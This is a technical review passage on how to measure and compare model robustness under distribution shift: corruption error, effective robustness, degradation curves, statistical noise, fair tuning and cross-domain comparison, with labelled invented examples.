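Mean corruption error (mCE) divides a network's error on each of the 15 corruptions by AlexNet's and averages the results, so AlexNet scores 100%. Adding up the errors at the five severity levels before dividing avoids the tiny denominators that a mild corruption might produce. Relative mCE first subtracts each network's error on clean photographs, so it compares how much accuracy the network and AlexNet lose to corruption.

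| Network | Error on clean photographs | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50. The comparison between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 is clearer because DenseNet-121 did worse on clean photographs but better on both corruption scores.

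AlexNet's error is a rougher measure of a corruption's difficulty than the error of a model trained on that corruption. AlexNet was trained on clean photographs, so its error on foggy ones reflects both the difficulty of fog and AlexNet's lack of training on it.

The choice of reference network can also change the ranking. Suppose network A gets 20% of blurred images and 60% of noisy ones wrong, and network B gets 40% and 35% wrong. If the reference network's errors are 40% and 80%, A's average score is 0.63 and B's is 0.72, so A ranks first. If the reference's errors are 80% and 40%, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.69, so B ranks first. Taking the geometric mean of the scores instead would put A ahead with either reference.

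### The linear trend and effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) describe one classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second loses almost three times as much accuracy but is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test. To judge whether its loss is unusual, they asked how accurate a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy normally is on the shifted test. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that in-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy on several shifted test sets very closely.

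Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this to more than 3,000 models and many more shifts. They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, which turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On these axes the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. R² was 0.996 for 219 models tested on ImageNet and its rebuilt version, and 0.984 for 162 satellite-image models tested on later years and scored on the worst region. In the cases they checked, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

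The trend shows why drops and ratios disagree. Suppose it is z′ = 0.9z − 0.4, where z and z′ are the in-distribution and shifted accuracies on the probit scale. Two models exactly on this line might have these scores:

| In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 91.9% | 5.8 points | 3.5 |
| 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points | 1.9 |

The drop favors the first model and the ratio favors the second, though both did just what their in-distribution accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

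ρ = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy predicted by the trend.

Effective robustness is zero for both models in the table. A model with 90% in-distribution accuracy should score 77.4% on the shifted test, so if it scores 80%, its effective robustness is 2.6 points.

The simpler scores also rely on an untested trend. Comparing drops assumes that every model normally loses the same number of points, and comparing ratios assumes that error normally grows by the same factor for every model. For physics models, whose errors have no upper limit, a tester could plot the logarithm of the shifted error against the logarithm of the in-distribution error. A constant ratio would give a line with a slope of 1. In PhysBiasBench, the change from the simple to the complex mixture gives a slope of only about 0.4 for unfamiliar time steps. If that slope is typical, models with lower in-distribution error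 will have higher ratios even when they are no less robust than expected.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted data than a model with standard training. Taori and colleagues used small changes between video frames to test networks trained to resist adversarial inputs. On one test, these networks averaged 6.7 points above the trend, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a training method causes.

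High effective robustness doesn't always mean better extrapolation either. CLIP's 36-point lead on drawings, in the experiment that removed similar images from its training data, is an example of effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the calculation, using log-odds instead of the probit scale, and notes that models trained on much more data tend to lie above the line set by ImageNet models. This may be only because their training data is closer to the shifted test.

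### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On tissue images from a hospital absent from training, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. On wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so a model's effective robustness there depends on which group it is compared with.

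Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) ran a much broader test in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuning more than 31,000 networks and evaluating them on 172 pairs of in-distribution and shifted datasets. In-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together along a clear line for only some of the pairs. For others, models with nearly identical in-distribution accuracy had very different shifted accuracy, all the models did badly on the shifted data, or the plotted points formed a cloud. In the first of these cases, the points form a vertical line, and effective robustness means little because a tiny change in in-distribution accuracy would greatly change the predicted shifted accuracy.

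Wenzel and colleagues found that, among measures that need no shifted data, in-distribution accuracy was the best single predictor of accuracy after the shift. They never saw models with higher in-distribution accuracy do systematically worse on the shifted data.

Within the shifted test sets, however, there are groups of examples on which models with better in-distribution accuracy have worse shifted accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from another. The correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over the whole shifted set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 X-rays, about 77% of the set.

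It may seem impossible for so large a subset to disagree with the whole, but two invented models show how it can happen.

| Model | In-distribution | On 77% of shifted cases | On the other 23% | All shifted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 72% | 50% | 67% |
| Y | 90% | 70% | 80% | 72% |

Y is worse on most of the shifted cases, but its large lead on the rest outweighs this.

A search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation will find one by chance unless the researchers take precautions, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlations on models they had not used in the search. They also showed that random subsets kept the positive trend, and that the most often misclassified examples had almost no correlation, so the method was not just collecting hard cases. In wildlife photographs, the selected images tended to show partly hidden animals or come from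 infrared cameras, while the rest looked more like the training data. Subset sizes varied a lot, and on a set of sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the images.

This is good evidence that an overall trend can hide groups for which the more accurate model is the worse choice. The overall ranking still holds, and it is what matters to a user whose cases resemble the whole test set. The search requires labels and the results of many models, so a user can't run it on new data in advance.

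*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that a benchmark meant to catch spurious correlations, shortcuts that work only in the training data, should not show a rising line. It derives conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on these shortcuts, and finds that most leading benchmarks show the line and so probably don't meet those conditions. By this argument, a tight line may reflect the test more than the models. Effective robustness is still useful when a tester has plotted enough models to see a trend, but testers can no longer safely assume that a trend exists.

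### Summarizing a whole curve

All of these scores compare models at one shift or average over several. A curve contains more information, which matters most when two curves cross. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to apply 14 gradual changes, such as heavier snow or a more painted style, and tested more than 40 classifiers. A design called ViT lost less accuracy than the others when the painted style was weak, but more when it was strong. Averaged over all changes and strengths, ViT had the worst score of the five designs compared, which hides its advantage under the weak painted style.

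Three common summaries are the slope of the curve, the area under it, and the tolerance distance, which is the largest shift size at which the error stays below a stated limit. Suppose two models have these errors:

| Shift size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Model Q | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

If straight lines join the points, the curves cross at a shift size of 2.54, where both errors are 0.13. Each summary can then favor either model. (Dividing the area by the width of the range turns it into an average error.)

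| Summary | Model P | Model Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope from 0 to 2 | 0.015 | 0.020 | P |
| Fitted slope from 0 to 4 | 0.133 | 0.020 | Q |
| Average error from 0 to 3 | 0.063 | 0.110 | P |
| Average error from 0 to 4 | 0.148 | 0.120 | Q |
| Tolerance distance, limit 0.10 | 2.33 | 1.00 | P |
| Tolerance distance, limit 0.15 | 2.67 | 3.50 | Q |

The slope is the weakest of the three because it ignores how high the curve starts, so a model that is equally bad everywhere has a slope of zero. The area takes height into account, but it depends on where the tester stops, and it treats every distance as equally important. Weighting each distance by how often it will occur fixes the problem of equal importance. If half of all uses are at distance 0, and 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% are at distances 1 to 4, P's expected error is 0.041 and Q's is 0.095. P is then clearly better, unless an error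 of 0.60 in even one of a hundred uses could cause a disaster.

The tolerance distance suits engineers who already know how much error they can accept. It is also useful when severity levels are unevenly spaced, as they often are in image tests, because stretching part of the horizontal axis changes slopes and areas but not which of two curves reaches the limit first. However, the ranking depends on the limit chosen, and here the winner changes when the limit passes 0.13. If a curve dips and rises again, as with the stiff robots, the tester should report the first crossing.

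Dünkel and colleagues apply a related idea to single images, defining an image's failure point as the lowest strength of a change, such as added snow, at which a classifier gets the image wrong. Failures accumulated gradually with snow, but most came at around the same strength with the cartoon style. They suggest that classifiers may have begun labeling the cartoon-style pictures as comic books, which is an ImageNet class. A slope would describe the snow curve fairly well but the cartoon curve badly.

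When two models' curves cross, the most useful things to report are the crossing point and each model's errors on either side of it. A single number is enough only if one curve lies below the other throughout.

### Is the difference larger than the noise?

Two curves may also cross by chance, because of the particular test cases or training runs. If a classifier scores 77% on 1,109 images, the size of one of Taori and colleagues' video tests, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.5 points, which could hide an effective robustness of one or two points. The trend line is also uncertain, so Taori and colleagues plotted a band around it as well as an interval for each model.

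Comparing two models case by case gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, model A alone classifies 50 correctly and model B alone classifies 20 correctly, so A leads by 3 percentage points. If their accuracies are 80% and 77%, treating the two scores as independent gives a confidence interval for the lead of −0.6 to 6.6 points. Accounting for the models' agreement on the other 930 images narrows the interval to 1.4 to 4.6 points.

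Intervals matter most for ratios, because a small baseline is hard to measure precisely. If each in-distribution error in the first example is uncertain by 0.004, B's ratio lies between 1.9 and 2.1, but A's lies between 4.2 and 6.3.

Like those in Shikhman's boundary tests, Chu and colleagues' intervals cover only the choice of test cases, not the spread between training runs. That spread can vary by task. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) compared results across 100 random seeds and found that better average performance went with a narrower range in time-series forecasting, but found no significant link in image classification. Testers therefore can't assume that the spread measured for one model applies to another.

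### Tuning and choosing models fairly

One model can also appear more robust than another because more effort went into it. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training methods on seven groups of datasets under the same conditions. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, achieved state-of-the-art results on all seven. They argue that a method for handling new domains is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing among the models it produces.

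Choosing which version of a model to compare by its score on the shifted test is the worst rule, because it favors models with more versions. Suppose a researcher trains 20 equally good versions of a model, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 scores will be 3.7 points too high on average, while the score of a rival model with only one version won't be inflated this way.

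Some evidence on reusing test sets is reassuring. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, rebuilt the test set of a popular question-answering benchmark after more than five years of heavy use and found no sign that models had overfitted the original. Miller attributes this to competing models making very similar predictions, which makes it less likely that one will outscore the others by luck.

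That protection is weaker when models with equal in-distribution accuracy perform very differently after a shift. On the tissue images, choosing a model by its shifted accuracy could raise the reported accuracy from 50% to 95%. The chosen model might be good for that hospital, but its score would no longer measure how well the training method works for a hospital whose data wasn't used to choose the model.

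A small validation sample from the shifted data is an unreliable basis for choosing a model's settings. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the rare groups in most of the validation sets had two examples each. With two classes, a model that guesses at random gets both examples right a quarter of the time. Validation scores were well above test scores, and choosing settings by them sometimes gave the wrong ones.

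It is better to tune models on a different shift from the one used to test them. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for this purpose, including speckle noise and mud-like spatter, and ask researchers to keep the 15 test corruptions out of training. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted accuracy on a new one better than any in-distribution measure did. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization doesn't address pretrained weights, which may carry information about the supposedly unseen domain. A tester comparing neural operators on rougher initial conditions could tune each design on moderately rough ones, with the same number of trials for each, and test on the roughest only once the settings are final.

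## How can degradation curves from different domains be compared?

Suppose a fluid-flow model's error doubles at a shift size of 1 and an image classifier's error doubles at a shift size of 3. This doesn't make the classifier three times as robust, because the two numbers measure different things. For the flow model, a shift size of 1 might mean that the fluid enters one metre per second faster. For the classifier, the shift size might be a distance between network features, which has no physical unit. If the flow tester switched to kilometres per hour, the flow model's error would double at 3.6, and the model would look more robust than the classifier.

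### Why standardising isn't enough

The usual remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation in the training data. This removes the units, but the result still depends on how widely the tester spread the training data. Temperatures spread evenly from 20 to 60 °C have a standard deviation of 11.5 °C, compared with 2.9 °C for temperatures spread evenly from 35 to 45 °C. A test at 80 °C is 3.5 standard deviations from the average of the wide range and 13.9 from the average of the narrow one. The second distance is four times the first, but the model trained on the narrow range extrapolates only 1.75 times as far, since 80 °C is 35 °C past the end of its range and 20 °C past the end of the other.

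Standardising also gives every variable equal weight in the distance. Suppose the correct answer depends on one variable, whose mean shifts by one standard deviation while its spread stays the same. The 2-Wasserstein distance is 1, and a model's accuracy falls by 10 points. Now suppose the dataset also records three variables that shift in the same way but don't affect the answer, and the model ignores them. The distance becomes √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. Accuracy still falls by 10 points, so the curve is half as steep, at 5 points per unit instead of 10.

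The distance grows with the number of variables, and this problem is extreme for images because every pixel is a variable. Brightening each of 10,000 pixels by one standard deviation gives a distance of 100. At twice the resolution, the same photographs have 40,000 pixels, and the same brightening gives a distance of 200 although the pictures look the same. Dividing by the square root of the number of variables would fix this, but it would also understate a shift in the one variable that matters. If that variable moves by 1 and three irrelevant ones don't change, the distance falls from 1 to 0.5.

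### The choice of variables

Even for a single pair of datasets, the distance between them depends on which variables describe them. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), Beucler, Gentine and colleagues trained networks to predict how clouds and other small-scale processes heat and moisten the air. The training data came from a simulated planet covered in water, with a surface 4 K colder than a reference climate. The test data came from the same planet with a surface 4 K warmer than the reference, and so 8 K warmer than in training.

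One of the inputs was specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in each kilogram of air. Warm air can hold much more vapour, so these values go far beyond the training range as the planet warms. Relative humidity divides the vapour by the most the air can hold, so it stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate. Beucler and colleagues compared the climates using the Hellinger distance, √(½∫(√p − √q)² dx), where p and q are the two probability densities. It is 0% when the distributions are identical and 100% when they don't overlap. At a height of about 4 km, the distance between the cold and warm climates was 35.1% for specific humidity and 8.2% for relative humidity.

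They also replaced temperature with a measure of buoyancy and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries away from the surface. The table gives the mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴.

| Network | Error in cold climate | Error in warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cold, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Trained cold, replaced inputs | 169 | 422 |
| Trained warm, original inputs | 386 | 362 |

The error of the network with the original inputs rose eight times as fast per kelvin of warming as that of the network with the replaced inputs. When each network's error is plotted against the humidity distance in its own inputs instead, the first network's slope is less than twice as steep as the second's. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the horizontal axis measures how much the planet changed or how much one of the network's inputs changed, and both are reasonable choices.

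Standardising would not have removed this difference, because the networks' inputs were already normalised and the Hellinger distance doesn't depend on units. The distance does depend on whether the tester compares variables one at a time or jointly. Switching to relative humidity loses no information, because a tester who knows the temperature and pressure can calculate either kind of humidity from the other. The Hellinger distance between the *joint* distributions of all the inputs is therefore the same before and after the switch, yet the switch alone cut the error in the warm tropics by a factor of 5 to 10.

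A smaller distance in a single variable doesn't guarantee a lower error either. Beucler and colleagues tried two ways of rescaling the evaporation heat, and the one with the slightly larger distance (9.9% against 9.5%) generalised better.

With photographs, the choice of variables can decide which test images count as shifted. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, selected unusual images from one collection in two ways. The first method looked for objects without their usual surroundings and selected an aeroplane's interior because no sky was visible. The second compared the meaning of the captions and selected an aeroplane against the sky in an otherwise odd scene. Madras and Zemel found that such choices can change a test's conclusions.

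### Putting errors on one scale

The vertical axis has similar problems, because the values that represent a perfect model and a useless one vary between scores. Forecast skill, for instance, is 1 minus the model's error divided by the error of a simple reference forecast, such as the average weather for that date, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model no better than the reference scores 0.

| Score | Perfect | No better than a trivial predictor | Worst possible |
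|---|---|---|---|
| Relative L2 error | 0% | 100% (predicting zero) | no limit |
| Accuracy, ten equal classes | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy, two equal classes | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Forecast skill | 1 | 0 | no limit below zero |

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% loses a quarter of its advantage over random guessing if there are ten classes, and half if there are two.

A tester can rescale each error between a trivial predictor and the best available reference, such as a matched model:

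rescaled score = (trivial error − model's error) ÷ (trivial error − reference error).

A score of 1 means the model is as good as the reference, and 0 means it is no better than the trivial predictor. All three errors have to come from the same shifted test. Here are three invented examples:

| Task | Trivial error | Reference error | Model's error | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow, relative error | 100% | 5% | 24% | 0.80 |
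| Photographs, ten classes | 90% | 10% | 26% | 0.80 |
| Temperature forecast | 4.0 °C | 1.0 °C | 1.6 °C | 0.80 |

The three models look equally good, but this comparison assumes, among other things, that the trivial predictors are equally weak and that the references are equally close to the best possible. Predicting zero everywhere is a very weak forecast of a flow. If the trivial predictor instead repeated the last frame and had an error of 30%, the flow model's score would fall to 0.24. Similarly, if a new forecasting model with an error of 0.5 °C became the reference, the temperature model's score would drop from 0.80 to 0.69, even though its own error had not changed.

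The score also gives equal weight to equal steps in error. With squared errors, the temperature score would be 0.90. Rescaling is therefore useful for spotting a model that has lost nearly all its skill, but the difference between a score of 0.7 in one domain and 0.8 in another means very little.

### Existing attempts at a common frame

*WILDS* collects ten datasets of real distribution shifts, with fixed splits and shared software. Researchers can use it to compare training methods on each dataset, but not to compare the size of the performance drop across datasets, because the metrics differ. For wildlife photographs, *WILDS* uses macro F1. For estimates of wealth from satellite images, it uses the correlation with survey results, taking the lower of the urban and rural figures. For product reviews, it uses the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. *WILDS* also doesn't measure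 the size of the shifts.

The average drop across *WILDS* isn't an estimate of the typical drop in practice, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets partly for their large drops. They also looked at other real shifts where performance didn't fall much, such as from day to night driving with a diverse enough training set.

DomainBed, the software behind Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison of training methods, gives every method the same tuning budget so that methods can be compared within a dataset. Averaging their accuracies across datasets can still mislead. In *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), a method called invariant risk minimisation averaged 73.0% over three datasets, while ordinary training averaged 63.1%. The whole lead came from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, where the scores were 60.2% and 29.9%. On the other two datasets, invariant risk minimisation averaged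 0.3 points lower than ordinary training.

*OoD-Bench* also tries to measure shifts in different datasets on the same scale. It considers features z that don't determine the correct label, such as the colour of a digit, and separates two kinds of shift. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets, and correlation shift comes from shared features whose link to the label changes:

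diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features in only one dataset,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over features in both,

where p describes the training data, q describes the test data, and the sum runs over the labels y. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two classes of digit, and half of all digits are red and half green. In training, 10% of red digits belong to class A and 90% of green ones do, while in the test these figures are reversed. Each colour's link to each label changes by 0.8, so the correlation shift is 0.8. The diversity shift is zero because both colours occur in both datasets. If all the test digits were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1.

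Ye and colleagues estimate these numbers from the features of a network trained to tell the two datasets apart. When they reversed the link between colour and digit in this way, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67, but MMD was only 0.01. A general distance between inputs, such as MMD, can therefore miss a shift that makes a classifier relying on colour fail.

The split is most useful for comparing methods. Ye and colleagues tested 15 special training methods against ordinary training. Three beat ordinary training on datasets with mostly diversity shift but did worse than it on datasets with mostly correlation shift. Two others did the reverse. A method's success in one domain is therefore better evidence about another domain if both have the same kind of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), for example, still uses the split and calls it particularly useful.

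But diversity shift and correlation shift can't serve as a common horizontal axis. Diversity shift is 1 whenever the datasets share no features, so it can't distinguish a test set just outside the training data from one far away. The formula for correlation shift requires separate classes, which a temperature field doesn't have. Ye and colleagues also warn that the size of either shift doesn't indicate how hard a dataset is.

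A more recent proposal, *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), compares scores rather than distances. It tests models that predict where vehicles will go. It splits one set of about 45,000 traffic scenes in three ways, holding out scenes with many irrelevant road users, greater safety risks, or unusual road layouts. Each model gets a quality score and a stability score, both of which divide a reference error by the model's error. For quality, the reference error comes from a naive model that sees only the vehicle's own past path. For stability, it comes from the same model design trained and tested on a random split. The table averages the scores over the three tests.

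| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the most stable but by far the least accurate, so the two scores need to be read together. Because neither score has units, researchers in other fields could calculate them too, although Navarro and colleagues tested only driving and acknowledge that choosing the reference is difficult.

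Their results show how much an unreliable reference can matter. The naive model's typical error in the final position was 10.6 m on the random split, but 8.0 m on familiar road layouts and 7.7 m on unfamiliar ones. Both experiments divide up the same scenes, so the scenes alone can't explain why errors were lower on both parts of the road-layout split than on the random split. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, and the naive model probably came out better in one run by chance. Its lower error on the road-layout test reduces every other model's quality score there.

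### Comparisons that hold up

A comparison between domains is fairly safe if stretching or squeezing either axis wouldn't change it. The ranking of methods within each domain meets this condition if it uses the error on the shifted data rather than the drop or the ratio. If method A has a lower error than method B at a given shift, it still does after any change of units. Testers can then count the domains in which each method wins. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win in at least nine out of ten independent domains only about 1% of the time.

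The tolerance distance can be compared across domains too, if it stays in each domain's own units and is divided by the distance users need. Suppose a climate model's error stays acceptable up to 2 K of warming, but its users need it to work up to 4 K. A factory inspection system tolerates light that is 30% dimmer, and the light in the factory varies by 10%. The ratio is 0.5 for the climate model and 3 for the inspection system. This doesn't necessarily mean the inspection system is six times as robust, because the size of the ratio depends on the scale. Whether the ratio is above or below 1 doesn't depend on the scale, so users can still use it to check whether the model covers the conditions they expect.

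Testers can also compare whether failure is gradual or abrupt. Rescaling the horizontal axis can make a steep rise in error look gradual, but a true jump remains a jump. To tell them apart, a tester can add shift levels between the two points where error rises most. If nearly all of the rise still falls between two neighbouring levels, the failure is abrupt. Testers should also check individual cases, because a hundred images that each fail suddenly at a different strength of snow produce a smooth average curve.

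Slopes on a shared axis aren't a reliable way to compare domains, as the example with irrelevant variables showed. Even within one domain, distance explained at most about a third of the variation in seasonal degradation. Areas under the curve have the same problem as slopes.

Power-law exponents don't depend on the units of distance, but they do depend on the distance measure. If error grows as the square of the distance, it does so whatever unit the distance is in. But when the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 shifts by a small amount δ, the Wasserstein distance is δ and the energy distance is about 0.56δ². An error that grows as δ² therefore has an exponent of 2 on the Wasserstein scale and 1 on the energy scale. Exponents also differ between equations measured on the same scale, so a difference between fluid flow and images wouldn't reveal much about either.

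### What every study should report

Many studies don't report enough for even the safer comparisons. Most of the studies of machine wear and faults that Braun and colleagues reviewed lacked tests on new conditions. They also used "robustness" to mean different things, such as resistance to noise, steady errors across battery types, or a lack of false alarms, so the results can't be combined. Some compared a model trained on simulated data covering a wider range of conditions with a model trained on less data, so the improvement may come from wider coverage rather than better extrapolation. One study fitted the constants of its fatigue laws to the whole dataset before splitting it, which leaked information about the test cases into the model.

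Research on probes, small models that read a larger model's internal activity, has similar gaps. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that no two surveyed studies used the same combination of shifted datasets, and that 54% tested only one type of shift. In object detection, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that progress on leaderboards can overstate robustness, and recommends testing several types of shift.

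At a minimum, a study should report:

- the range and spread of each training variable, including any simulated or pretraining data
- what the test changes, in which direction and in what physical units, and whether the correct output for a given input stays the same
- the formula for shift size, the variables it includes and how it scales them
- the raw error in-distribution and at three or more shift sizes, with the formula for the error
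- the error of a trivial predictor and of a matched model or other reference on the same tests
- the variation between training runs, separately from the variation between test cases
- which data the researchers used to choose settings and fit any physical constants
- the largest error that users could accept, and the shifts they expect to meet

A study with room for only one table should use it to report the raw errors of the model and both references at each shift size.
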